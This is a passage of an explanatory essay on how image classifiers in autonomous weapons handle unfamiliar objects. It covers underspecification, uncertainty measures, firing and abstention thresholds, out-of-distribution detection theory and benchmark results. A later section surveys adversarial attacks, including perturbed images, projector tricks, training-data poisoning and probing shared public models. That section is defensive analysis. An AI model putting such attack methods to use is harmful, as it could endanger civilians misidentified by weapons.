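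A classifier that must always choose between military and civilian divides the whole space of possible images into two regions. *Open-Category Classification*, an online essay, argues that both regions are much too large because they extend far beyond the training examples. A harvester unlike any of those examples still falls in one of the regions, but no similar example helped determine which.

The boundary could therefore run in many places without affecting the test results, just as one tank classifier could rely on tracks and another on turrets. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. They looked for this in systems for computer vision, medical imaging,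 language and health records. For each, they varied choices that made no difference to the ordinary test score, such as the random seed, a number that sets a network's starting values. They then stress-tested the models, for example by adding noise to images or breaking down results by group.

The models had the same ordinary test scores, but their results on these stress tests varied, whereas a general fall in performance would have affected them all similarly. An arbitrary choice made during training can therefore determine how a system behaves after people start using it, and the ordinary test score does not reveal this beforehand.

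### Five models and one harvester

In a hypothetical example, developers train five models on the same vehicle images, each with a different random seed, and all five do equally well in testing. The developers then show them the harvester.

| Model | Probability that the object is military | Uncertainty in that answer, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
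| 4 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Average | 0.61 | 0.25 |

Perhaps the first three models depend mainly on the vehicle's bulk and flat metal sides, and the other two on whether it has a gun. The training images give no reason to trust any one model more than the others, so weighting them equally makes sense. The average probability is then 0.61.

The last column uses entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. If p is the probability that the object is military, the entropy is

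H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The result is 0 bits when p is 0 or 1, because the answer is then certain, and reaches its maximum of 1 bit when p is 0.5. For the average probability of 0.61, it is 0.96 bits, which is close to the uncertainty of a coin toss.

This total can be split in two:

total uncertainty = data uncertainty + model uncertainty

H(average of the p's) = average of the H(p)'s + the remainder

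0.96 = 0.25 + 0.71

The average entropy of the five separate answers is 0.25 bits. This is the data uncertainty, which is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, after learning which model to trust. The other 0.71 bits, nearly three quarters of the total, are the model uncertainty, which comes from disagreement between the models.

If all five models instead gave a probability of 0.61 for a heat sensor's image of a distant lorry, the average would again be 0.61 and the total uncertainty would again be 0.96 bits. But all of it would be data uncertainty, because their outputs would be identical.

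The split is less precise than the decimals suggest. The 0.25 bits are only an estimate of how ambiguous the image is, made by models that have learned nothing about harvesters. A person would probably find the image clear. The 0.71 figure is more useful because it shows that training did not determine how the models should classify the image.

A drone carrying only the first model would score the harvester 0.99 for military, and one carrying only the fifth would score it 0.04. Since all five models passed the same tests, whether the farmer was in danger would have depended on the random seed.

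### How high the threshold should be

The inequality that Schmitt and Schauss proposed for human attackers also gives a firing threshold for the drone. Let p be the probability that the object is military, V the value of destroying a real target and C the harm done by attacking a civilian object by mistake. The expected gain, pV, exceeds the expected harm, (1 − p)C, if

p > C / (C + V)

If a wrongful attack is 50 times as bad as a correct one is good, then C = 50V and the threshold is 50/51, or about 0.98.

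At that threshold, a drone carrying only the first model attacks the harvester, while one carrying any of the other four holds fire. A drone that uses the average of all five also holds fire, because the average is far below the threshold. The attack has an expected benefit of about 0.5V when calculated from the first model's 0.99, but an expected loss of about 19V when calculated from the average.

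This calculation illustrates how disagreement between models should affect a decision, but it is not the legal test. The legal test sets no numerical threshold and includes the duty to verify the target. The formula also leaves out the option of observing the target again.

There is also no agreed way to choose the figure of 50. If C and V were equal, the threshold would be 0.5 and the average of 0.61 would justify an attack, even though two of the five models estimated the chance of a military vehicle at 10 per cent or less.

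### When every model makes the same mistake

Comparing several models helps only if they disagree. Suppose the five had instead given the harvester probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.98. The average would be 0.986, so the drone would attack even with a threshold of 0.98. Model uncertainty would be about 0.001 bits, which would place the harvester among the most familiar objects the drone had encountered.

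This could easily happen, because all five models learned from the same images. If every large vehicle in those images with flat metal sides was military, all five might treat flat metal sides as a sign of a military vehicle. D'Amour and colleagues mention a real example from medicine. A program for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on the ink marks that surgeons had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. A program that ignored the ink would have done worse on the training data, so training more copies with different seeds would probably not have exposed the problem.

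A better-known example is probably fictional. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) retell, as a parable, the story of an American army program that seemed to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. The program had learned to measure brightness, because one set of photographs was taken on sunny days and the other on cloudy days. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* traces many versions of the story, which disagree about the details, and concludes that it probably never happened.

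Taylor and colleagues also describe a cautious framework for using several models, called "Knows What It Knows". The learner keeps every model that still fits the evidence and assigns a category only when all of them agree. When they disagree, a person supplies the correct label, and the learner discards the models that got it wrong. Under certain conditions, the learner makes no critical errors and needs only a limited number of these labels. With the first set of five models, a person would have to label the harvester.

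The guarantee holds only if at least one of the models is right. With the second set, all five agree on the wrong answer, so the learner makes no query. Taylor and colleagues also noted that efficient methods of this kind existed only for simple models, such as small sets or formulas with few variables. In 2016, these methods were far from working on large neural networks.

Developers can deliberately look for disagreement between models. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) describes a method that trains a set of models to differ from one another while still fitting the training data, then uses a few extra labelled examples to choose between them. For a weapon, this would have to happen before launch. It could reveal that a model that depends on flat metal sides and one that depends on guns both fit the training images. Developers would then know which extra images they needed, although they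 could still overlook a feature that none of their models used.

### When a classifier should abstain

If the drone can refer the decision to a person, rather than only attack or fly on, it needs a rule for when to do so. The standard one is Chow's rule, from 1970. Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and abstaining, which here means referring the decision, carries a smaller penalty, c. If the most likely category has probability p, choosing it carries an average penalty of 1 − p. The classifier should abstain whenever 1 − p is greater than c.

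*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out the rule for two categories. If p is now the probability that an object is military, the classifier should answer

- "military" if p is above 1 − c
- "civilian" if p is below c
- nothing if p lies between the two.

With c at 0.2, the classifier abstains when the probability is between 0.2 and 0.8, so it abstains on the harvester, whose average is 0.61. Outside this range, the exact probability doesn't matter, since 0.88 and 0.96 both give the answer "military".

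A weapon needs a version that weighs the two errors differently, because hitting a harvester is much worse than missing a tank. Suppose again that C = 50V. Suppose also that the delay from asking a person loses 0.1V, and that the person always answers correctly. Asking is better than attacking if the expected harm of a wrongful attack, (1 − p) × 50V, exceeds 0.1V, which it does when p is below 0.998. Asking is better than flying on if p is above 0.1. The drone should therefore attack without asking only if p is above 0.998, so even the first model's score of 0.99 would lead it to ask. Real people make mistakes and may take longer to answer, which would lower this threshold.

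Chow's rule gives the best possible decisions only if the probabilities are correct. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes knowing them exactly as impossible in practice. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) restates the rule so that a classifier should abstain when the gap between its estimated probabilities and the true ones exceeds a limit that varies by input. For the harvester, the first model's estimate is 0.99 and the true probability is close to zero. The gap is nearly as large as possible, but the drone can't calculate it because it has only the estimate.

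Chow's rule also makes no separate allowance for unseen inputs. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) derives the best rule when some inputs come from outside the training data. The rule depends on how uncertain the category is and how typical the input is of familiar data rather than unfamiliar data. A classifier using it could reject a harvester that scored 0.99 because its image was so unusual. If there is no extra penalty for unseen inputs, the rule is the same as Chow's. To apply this rule, a drone would have to estimate how common the image is among familiar objects and among unfamiliar ones, but its training data contain none of the unfamiliar ones.

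### High confidence far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a common type of neural network gives high confidence scores to objects that are sufficiently unlike its training data. These networks use an operation called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

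1. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, the raw score for every category changes at a constant rate, along a straight line.
2. Anyone who starts from the origin (the point where every input number is zero) and keeps going in one direction will eventually enter a region that has no outer edge, and will stay in it.
3. In that region, the raw score for one category almost always rises faster than the others. The gap between them therefore grows without limit, and the confidence score approaches 1.

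With two categories, the leading category's confidence score is 1 / (1 + e^(−g)), where g is the gap between the raw scores. If the gap grows by 2 for every unit of distance, confidence is 0.88 after one unit, 0.998 after three and 0.99995 after five, even though the added distance provides no evidence for the leading category.

A higher threshold does not solve this problem. A threshold of 0.999 would stop the drone at three units but not at four. Engineers sometimes divide all the raw scores by a constant to make a network less confident, but this too only delays the rise in confidence. Hein and colleagues conclude that a reject option based on the confidence score cannot catch these inputs, and that preventing the effect seems to require changing the network itself.

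The theorem holds only if no two categories have scores that change identically in the outer region. Hein and colleagues consider it very unlikely that normal training would produce such scores. A much more important limitation is that the theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel brightness has a maximum, so images cannot get arbitrarily far from the training data in this sense, and the theorem does not apply to them directly. A photograph of a harvester contains the same range of brightness as a photograph of a tank, so the theorem cannot establish that a drone will be overconfident about harvesters. It does show that nothing in the design of a ReLU network makes confidence fall as inputs become less like the training data.

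Some other designs do become less confident far from their training data. In an older design, the radial basis function network, each score depends on how close the input is to stored training examples. Hein and colleagues proved that far from all of these examples, every category gets roughly the same confidence. With tank, lorry and bus as the categories, each would get about a third, and a drone with a threshold of 0.9 would hold fire. This helps only if the network's measure of distance puts a harvester far from tanks. Hein and colleagues called getting the same guarantee for a class of neural networks an important open problem. Meanwhile, they proposed training networks to give low confidence to images of random noise.

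### A guarantee for familiar cases

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee without requiring the classifier's probabilities to be correct. It produces a set of plausible labels instead of a single one. In a common version, developers set aside, say, 99 labelled images that the classifier did not learn from. They measure how badly the correct label fits each image by subtracting the probability the classifier gave that label from 1. They take the 95th smallest of these 99 numbers as the limit. For a new image, the method calculates the same number for every possible label and keeps the labels whose numbers are no higher than the limit.

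If the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, its number is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the order. It will therefore fall within the limit at least 95 per cent of the time, and whenever it does, the set includes the correct label. This holds for any classifier, though a poor one will often produce sets that contain several labels.

Suppose the limit is 0.7, so the method keeps every label with a probability of at least 0.3. If an image gets 0.6 for military and 0.4 for civilian, the method keeps both labels, and a drone could treat this as a reason not to fire. The first model gives the harvester 0.99 for military and 0.01 for civilian, so the method keeps only the wrong label, "military".

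The harvester does not disprove conformal prediction's guarantee, because it violates the guarantee's main assumption, exchangeability. Old and new cases are exchangeable if swapping them would not change how likely the whole collection is. That assumption fails if the 99 old images come from a proving ground and the new one comes from a farm at harvest time. Taylor and colleagues raise a related problem in which an enemy learns how a tank classifier works and starts disguising tanks. The new images then differ from the old ones because the enemy is responding to the classifier.

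Even among familiar objects, the 95 per cent guarantee holds only on average. If school buses make up 4 per cent of the vehicles in an area, a drone could get every bus wrong and still meet the guarantee. Taylor and colleagues consider this kind of guarantee insufficient where a single error could be very harmful.

### Whether software can learn to detect unseen inputs

The remaining possibility is to build a separate detector that learns what familiar images look like and flags everything else. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines when this is possible in principle for a detector that trains only on familiar data and then meets a mixture of familiar and unseen inputs. The paper counts detection as learnable if the detector's error approaches the best achievable as the training data grow, whatever unseen inputs turn up within a specified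 range. It proves that detection cannot meet this standard without restrictions on where the data come from, although ordinary classification can meet a standard like this without them.

One obstacle to recognising unfamiliar objects is that they can look the same as familiar ones. Suppose a lorry and a harvester can produce the same blurred image at long range, and the training data include lorries but no harvesters. The best policy is to treat the image as familiar if one in a hundred such images over the farmland shows a harvester, but to flag it as unfamiliar if 99 in a hundred do. The training data would be the same in both cases, so the classifier cannot learn from them which policy is better.

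Detection of unfamiliar objects can fail even when they do not overlap with familiar ones. Fang and colleagues proved this under certain conditions, and *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) extended the result. A finite set of tank photographs is consistent with infinitely many boundaries between tanks and everything else. To avoid accepting a non-tank under any of these boundaries, a detector would have to reject almost any image that was not a copy of a training image, so it would reject most tanks too.

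They also show that if a share α of the inputs are unseen, no method can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) in every possible case. When one input in ten is unseen, this limit is 9 per cent. A program that flagged nothing would have an error of 10 per cent, so in the worst case a sophisticated detector would improve on it by at most one percentage point.

Garov and Chaudhuri also disprove a conjecture from the 2022 version of Fang's paper, which held that detection is learnable if a family of rules simple enough for ordinary learning contains a perfect detector. Their counterexample is a very simple family in which each rule accepts every number between 0 and 1 except one. A learner cannot work out which number is the exception, however many acceptable numbers it sees.

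These results concern guarantees for every possible case, so a detector without such a guarantee may still work well on harvesters. Both papers also identify conditions under which detection is learnable. Fang and colleagues found that it is possible for images when the unseen ones clearly differ from the familiar ones in both subject and style. Garov and Chaudhuri proved a similar result for inputs that lie at least a known distance from all familiar ones. Their detector accepts anything within that distance of a training image and flags the rest. It never accepts an unseen input, and with enough training images it rejects few familiar ones.

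If the familiar images have a known maximum spread, developers can calculate in advance a number of training images that will always be sufficient. Without such a limit, the method still works with enough images, but no single number is sufficient in every case. An army could therefore write the required number into a contract only if the maximum spread is known.

A combine harvester is a difficult case by these standards because it is a large machine that the same camera might record in the same fields as a tank. Its image may therefore differ from the familiar ones in subject but hardly in style. Garov and Chaudhuri show that detection is sometimes possible without a wide gap, for example if probability changes smoothly across familiar images, at no more than a known rate. But engineers would have to know that rate, or the width of the gap, before they could rely on the guarantee, and they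 cannot measure how far images of tanks are from images of objects they did not think to photograph.

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors often do better in practice than the theory implies because the data in standard tests have convenient properties, such as a clear separation between familiar and unseen images. This is a reason to be cautious about using test results to predict what a weapon will do, because an enemy who disguises vehicles is trying to remove that separation. Fang and colleagues conclude that different situations will need different detection methods.

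More information about the place where the drone will fly can help. *SCOD* (2024) examines how to classify familiar inputs while rejecting the rest. It proves that no method can guarantee success from familiar data alone without making assumptions about where the data come from, and notes that many existing methods try to do this. It then proposes a method that also uses an unlabelled mixture of familiar and unseen inputs. For the drone, this could be footage from a reconnaissance flight over the same farmland. Nobody would have to label the harvesters in it, but the footage would have to be recent, because a flight in May would record fields with no harvesters in them.

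## Laboratory experiments on machine uncertainty

Theory has not settled whether software can detect that a combine harvester is unlike its training data, so researchers run experiments. They mostly use ordinary photographs of animals, vehicles and household objects, because anyone can download large labelled collections of them.

### How an experiment runs

Researchers train a classifier on one collection of images, often CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. They test it on photographs that they held back, then on copies of the same photographs with added blur, fog or noise. The correct labels stay the same, so the researchers can still count errors. Finally, they show the classifier images that fit none of its categories, such as photographs of house numbers.

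Accuracy is the share of correct answers. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence scores and the actual frequency of correct answers. To calculate it, researchers group answers with similar scores and compare each group's average score with its accuracy. Suppose 60 out of 100 answers score about 0.95 and 54 of them are right. That is 90 per cent, so the gap is 0.05. The other 40 score about 0.70 and 24 of them are right, which makes a gap of 0.10. Weighted by the size of the groups, the calibration error is

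0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07

Neither measure works for house numbers, because every answer is wrong. Instead, researchers use a detector that scores how familiar each image looks. They set a threshold that 95 per cent of familiar images pass, then measure the share of foreign images that also pass. That share would be zero for a perfect detector and 95 per cent for one that scored images at random. Another common measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random familiar image gets a higher familiarity score than a random foreign one. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for random scoring.

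Suppose a drone comes across 1,000 objects, 20 of them of an unseen kind. Its detector accepts 95 per cent of familiar objects and 10 per cent of unseen ones, so it rejects 49 of the 980 familiar objects and lets 2 of the 20 unseen ones through. The detector no longer protects those two, though the drone might still not attack them, since the classifier may label them "lorry" or "bus".

This detector would do better than most of those in the experiments below. Even so, a person who checked all 67 of its rejections would find that 49 of them, nearly three in four, were familiar objects rejected by mistake.

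### Raw confidence scores

The simplest detector is a threshold on the confidence score, which needs no extra training and almost no extra computing.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested whether 14 image classifiers could tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones. The familiar images came from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and the unfamiliar ones from three other collections. With the threshold set to accept 95 per cent of familiar images, the classifiers also accepted 66.5 per cent of the unfamiliar ones on average. At those rates, a drone that encountered 980 familiar objects and 20 unfamiliar ones would accept about 13 of the unfamiliar objects and reject 49 of the familiar ones.

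A classifier can be confident about unfamiliar objects and unsure about familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish cars from lorries and then showed it dogs. It labelled many of the dogs as lorries, with about the same confidence as for real lorries. Classifiers are also often unsure about familiar photographs that contain several objects, because more than one label could be right. Li and colleagues found that confidence scores poorly separated such photographs from images of unfamiliar objects, with an AUROC of only about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. A drone that relied on low confidence to detect unfamiliar targets could therefore mistake a harvester for a military vehicle and attack it, or hold fire on a tank because a lorry was parked beside it.

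The scores also become less reliable when familiar objects appear in new conditions. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* by altering photographs from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in 16 ways, including blur, snow and fog, each at five strengths. As the changes grew stronger, every method they tested became less accurate and less well calibrated.

One of these methods was temperature scaling, in which engineers divide the raw scores by a constant chosen using familiar images. It worked well on unaltered and slightly altered photographs, but its calibration error rose sharply as the changes grew. In a separate test on advertisement-click data, the rescaled probabilities were worse than the raw ones once the data had changed. An army could therefore calibrate a classifier carefully on summer photographs and still get misleading scores in winter.

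### Random dropout and ensembles

Dropout switches off randomly chosen units of a network. Engineers normally use it only during training, but they can also leave it on afterwards. The network then gives a slightly different answer each time it processes the same image, and averaging many runs partly accounts for model uncertainty. An ensemble averages the answers of several separately trained networks, like the five that gave different answers for the harvester.

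Ovadia and colleagues compared these methods on the altered photographs. The table gives each method's median calibration error and the error it reached or exceeded on the worst quarter of the altered test sets.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, worst quarter | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, worst quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
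| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

If a confidence score of 0.93 were too high by 0.288, about 64 out of 100 answers with that score would be right, compared with about 88 if it were too high by 0.053.

The advantage of ensembles does not seem to come from size alone, since single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or strong changes. Most of the benefit came from the first five networks. But five networks need five times the computing and memory of one, which could be a problem on a small drone. Dropout also needs repeated runs, but only one network's memory.

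Ensembles also did best in a harder test on genetic sequences. The classifiers had learned ten kinds of bacteria, and the test added 60 kinds they had not seen. Even with ensembles, fewer than 65 per cent of the answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 were correct.

Li and colleagues argue against using model uncertainty to detect unfamiliar objects. They say it shrinks as a network learns from more images of familiar objects, even though unseen objects remain just as unfamiliar. They trained the last layer of a network to recognise aeroplanes, dogs and lorries, and estimated its model uncertainty. As they added training images, the estimate became less useful for detecting images of anything else.

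That experiment probably overstates the problem for a full ensemble because it varied only the last layer. Ovadia and colleagues had already found that last-layer methods did worse than applying dropout throughout the network. More data also does not always remove disagreement. For example, a million more pictures of tanks with both tracks and a turret would not settle how an ensemble should classify a tracked excavator.

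### Distance from the training data

Before a network scores its categories, it turns the image into a list of numbers, which engineers call features. A distance-based detector compares these features with those of the training images and rejects the image if they are too far apart. A common measure, the Mahalanobis distance, accounts for how widely the features vary across the training images.

Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and lorries, which it recognised with 95 per cent accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The network's features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and the distance method's AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. The training had not required the network to learn how dogs differ from cats. For the same reason, a network that only has to separate tanks from lorries and buses may not learn how a harvester differs from a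 tank.

A better formula for distance would not fully solve this. Li and colleagues trained a detector on the features of both familiar and foreign images, which gave it information that no real detector would have in advance. It still could not fully separate the hardest foreign images from the familiar ones.

In other cases, the features contained the necessary information, but irrelevant features obscured it when the distance method used them all. When Li and colleagues kept only the most useful features, the method's AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But it was hard to know which features to keep, because those that worked best for one foreign collection made detection worse for others. Engineers who tuned a drone's detector to flag harvesters as unfamiliar might therefore make it worse at flagging fairground rides.

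### Generative models

A classifier learns to choose between categories, whereas a generative model learns how likely each possible image is, so in principle it can reject unlikely images without any categories.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that a generative model can assign a higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to the kind it was trained on. They trained a model on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10 and then tested it on photographs of house numbers. The model assigned a higher likelihood to the house numbers than to the animals and vehicles.

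The researchers reported likelihood in bits for each of the 3,072 numbers that encode an image (32 by 32 points in three colours), with fewer bits meaning a more likely image. New photographs from CIFAR-10, the familiar kind, averaged 3.46 bits per number, while pictures of house numbers averaged 2.39, or about 3,300 fewer bits per image. A detector that rejected unlikely images would therefore have rejected the familiar photographs before the house numbers.

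Two other types of generative model behaved the same way. But a model trained on house numbers did not rate the pictures of animals and vehicles as more likely than the house numbers. For a simplified version of their model, Nalisnick and colleagues could explain the difference by the average and spread of the data, which have little to do with what a picture shows.

Newer generative models have not reliably solved this problem, although they produce much better pictures. Li and colleagues tested a 2023 diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise. The model, trained on ImageNet, recognized photographs from a collection of plants and animals as unfamiliar fairly well, but failed on close-ups of textures. When the researchers added noise to the textures, the model often restored them accurately, although it had never trained on them.

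Li and colleagues also give a hypothetical example in which a model learns from 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If it learns how common each breed is, it will typically rate any one dog as about 100 times less likely than any one cat. Those ratings are correct, but they don't help identify images that show neither animal. A drone's model could likewise rate one of many tank variants as unlikely only because each variant is rare.

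### Whether detectors answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues think these failures all occur because the methods don't measure whether an image came from outside the familiar set. A confidence score indicates which category fits best, a distance measures whether the features are unusual, and a generative model estimates how likely an image is among familiar ones. Whether an image came from outside that set also depends on what unfamiliar images exist.

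Adding a category for "everything else" does not necessarily enable a network to recognize unfamiliar objects. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "everything else". The network assigned bottles and cans, which resemble cups, to the extra category, but did not reliably do so with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. A drone trained with cars and tractors in this category might therefore assign a harvester to it but not a mobile crane.

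Developers can also train the network to give low confidence to a large set of foreign images. This improved detection for most of the foreign collections Li and colleagues tried, but not for handwritten digits. It also reduced the network's accuracy on familiar kinds of object in altered conditions by more than 10 per cent. A drone trained this way could attack fewer harvesters but fail more often to recognise a tank in snow.

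The evidence supports a narrower claim than the one in the paper's title. A classifier trained only on familiar categories is not required to learn what distinguishes unfamiliar ones, but it may do so anyway. Some detectors work very well on some combinations of familiar and unfamiliar images, but it is hard to know in advance which combinations.

### How far larger models have narrowed the gap

Bigger networks trained on more varied images are usually better at detecting unfamiliar ones. In tests by Li and colleagues, the confidence score failed to flag 71 per cent of the texture images as unfamiliar when used with a small network trained only on ImageNet. The figure fell to 48 per cent with ViT-G/14, a much larger network first trained on images from across the internet.

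Progress was slower on foreign images that resembled the familiar ones. Even with ViT-G/14's features, a detector trained on both familiar and foreign images had an AUROC more than 5 percentage points below perfect. Li and colleagues treat this as the best that any detector using the same features could do. But their detector was linear, so a more complex one might do somewhat better.

Some of the gains also came from making fewer things unfamiliar to the networks. In one comparison, the best networks had already been trained on the larger collection that supplied the test images meant to be unfamiliar, and their results improved sharply. This is a benefit if the collection covers what a weapon will encounter. It is less reassuring about objects that were also absent from the internet images, such as improvised farm vehicles or buildings in a newly destroyed town.

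#### Models that compare images with words

Vision-language models can compare a photograph with any list of words. An engineer can enter "tank", "lorry" and "bus" and get a score for each without collecting new training images. Many recent detectors use scores from CLIP, an early and widely used model of this type.

De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, tested seven detectors of unfamiliar images on 17 collections of familiar ones, and compared three vision-language models. With CLIP, every detector failed badly on at least one collection. Even the detector with the best worst-case result let through 89 per cent of the unfamiliar images on its worst collection, hardly better than if it had ignored the images.

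The best detector for one collection was often a poor choice for another. Replacing only the underlying model changed which detector performed best in 7 of 13 test settings. An army that chose its detector from a published ranking might therefore have to choose again after a software upgrade.

De la Jara and colleagues attribute this to the evidence each detector uses. Some detectors measure how strongly an image matches its best category, while others measure how much stronger that match is than the rest. When the familiar images showed 200 species of bird, a detector that measured the strength of the best match let through 2 per cent of the unfamiliar images, compared with 23 per cent for one that measured its lead over the others. On ImageNet, measuring the lead worked better.

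CLIP's results on satellite images were close to chance. Even familiar satellite images did not clearly match any of the category names, probably because CLIP learned mostly from ordinary photographs. A drone's image-recognition system could have the same difficulty with farmland seen from above.

The proposed method accepts an image only if it passes the original detector and two further checks, one for each type of evidence. The extra checks cut the average share of foreign images accepted from 42.6 to 30.5 per cent for one detector, and from 38.1 to 28.8 per cent for another. In the example with 1,000 objects, the method would still accept about 6 of the 20 unseen ones.

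*COOkeD* (2025) compared CLIP-based detectors and also found a wide gap between easy and hard foreign images. In the hardest case, where the familiar images were textures and the foreign images were close to them, no detector had an AUROC above 0.70. Adding an ordinary classifier trained on the familiar images narrowed the gap. For a weapon, this would mean collecting and labelling images of targets, work that vision-language models had seemed to make unnecessary.

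Newer approaches use large language models that accept images, and *Vision Also You Need* (2026) reports consistent improvements over several CLIP-based methods. Its tests used images of birds, cars, food and pets, as well as ImageNet.

#### Familiar objects in unfamiliar settings

Models of this kind also make mistakes about common objects. In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested ten of them, including GPT-4o and Gemini, on about 40,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an image contained a particular object. The images included street scenes recorded for self-driving cars. The hard cases showed objects in an unusual form, or objects with little connection to the main subject of the picture.

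Most of the models were 20 to 30 per cent less accurate on the hard cases than on ordinary ones; for GPT-4o the figure was 26 per cent. They were especially likely to miss objects. Several found around 90 per cent of the objects in ordinary cases but 26 to 43 per cent fewer in the hard ones, and two found fewer than half. Missing a person at the edge of the image matters as much as mistaking a harvester for a tank if the weapon has to break off its attack when it detects civilians nearby.

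Asking the models to reason step by step raised the accuracy of three of them by about 10 per cent on the hard cases but slightly lowered it on the easier unfamiliar ones.

Lin and colleagues chose as hard cases the objects that two other vision-language models both matched poorly, which explains part of the drop. The ten models are also older than the best ones available in late 2026, which may do better. These experiments measured wrong answers, so they do not show whether the models could have recognised the hard cases and declined to answer.

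### Deliberately altered inputs

The experiments so far measure what happens when unfamiliar images appear by accident. Other researchers look for changes to an image that make a classifier fail, often ones a person would barely notice.

Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022), in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, describe several experiments that fooled image classifiers and consider what they mean for autonomous weapons. Slightly altered images led classifiers to label school buses as ostriches and turtles as rifles. Researchers have also made classifiers mislabel a real stop sign without putting stickers on it, by changing the light on the sign in a way that people could hardly see, using only a cheap projector, a camera and a computer.

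An enemy can also corrupt the training data, or probe a finished classifier to learn what data it was trained on. In another experiment, a classifier still labelled a slightly altered image of a lorry correctly, but the software meant to explain the label pointed only to the cloudy sky. An operator who relied on that explanation would not have known what the classifier was using to identify the lorry.

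Amoroso and colleagues wrote in 2022 that no patch could prevent altered inputs or corrupted training data, because both exploit weaknesses built into current methods. They argue for human control partly on these grounds, since no person would mistake the altered image of a bus for an ostrich. The argument is good if a person sees the image and has time to act, but it does not cover every kind of deception, because people also fall for decoys and camouflage.

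An enemy may be able to find a weapon's weaknesses without access to the weapon. Feldman, Dant and Massey point out in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (2019) that developers often adapt a few large public models to new tasks. Anyone can download such a model and search it for weaknesses. Adapting it to military aircraft, for example, changes only a small part of the network, so many of the weaknesses are likely to remain. If several weapons use the same model, a weakness found in it may affect all of them.

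Feldman and colleagues recommend developing several different models for the same task and changing them regularly, so that an enemy who obtains one cannot rely on it. They also want systems to indicate when their confidence is low. That signal is useful only if the enemy's change lowers the confidence score.

An average error rate is a poor guide here because the enemy chooses the inputs. Suppose a detector always rejects nine of ten kinds of unseen object and always accepts the tenth. Its average acceptance rate is 10 per cent, so if the drone comes across two objects of each kind, the detector accepts 2 of the 20. An enemy who discovers the weakness can make all 20 look like the tenth kind, and the detector will then accept all of them, although it has not changed and its published error rate is still correct for an even mixture.

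An enemy that makes its tanks look like buses can endanger civilians even if it only wants to protect the tanks. The drone will start missing tanks, and the attacking army may respond by lowering the threshold or by training the classifier to treat some buses as tanks. Either change puts real buses at greater risk.

### From benchmark images to a battlefield

Benchmark experiments are useful for disproving general claims. The test with house numbers disproved the claim that an image must be familiar if a generative model rates it as likely. The experiments with altered photographs showed that a well-calibrated classifier does not always stay well calibrated in new conditions. These results should make an army doubt similar claims about a weapon, even though the experiments did not test any weapons.

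Good laboratory results carry over less well to the battlefield. De la Jara and colleagues found that a detector's success on one collection of photographs did little to predict its success on another, and battlefield images differ from both. People usually take photographs so that the subject is large and easy to see. A drone may record the same object from above, partly hidden by smoke and only a few dozen pixels wide. Ovadia and colleagues added fog, snow or blur to photographs, one distortion at a time, but a damaged tank may have snow on its turret, burnt paint and an unusual outline all at once. Tests on radar and military images come closer to these conditions.

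The percentages can also make detectors look worse than they are. Some supposedly foreign images in the older ImageNet tests look very much like familiar ones, and De la Jara and colleagues found at least one duplicate. When they checked visual similarity, between 93.7 and 99.3 per cent of the foreign images resembled familiar ones closely enough to pass the usual threshold. A detector that accepts such an image is marked wrong, but it may have recognised something that really is there. De la Jara and colleagues therefore used a newer set of tests that avoids known problems of this kind.

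Most benchmarks judge each image once, whereas a drone records many images of the same object. If it attacks only when several images agree, this may prevent some mistakes. But if it acts on the first image that passes, each further look is another chance of error. With a 10 per cent chance of accepting a harvester in each image, and ten independent images, the chance of accepting it at least once is

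1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65

Successive images of one harvester are not independent, so the true figure would probably be lower. Finding it would require footage of harvesters taken from an approaching drone.

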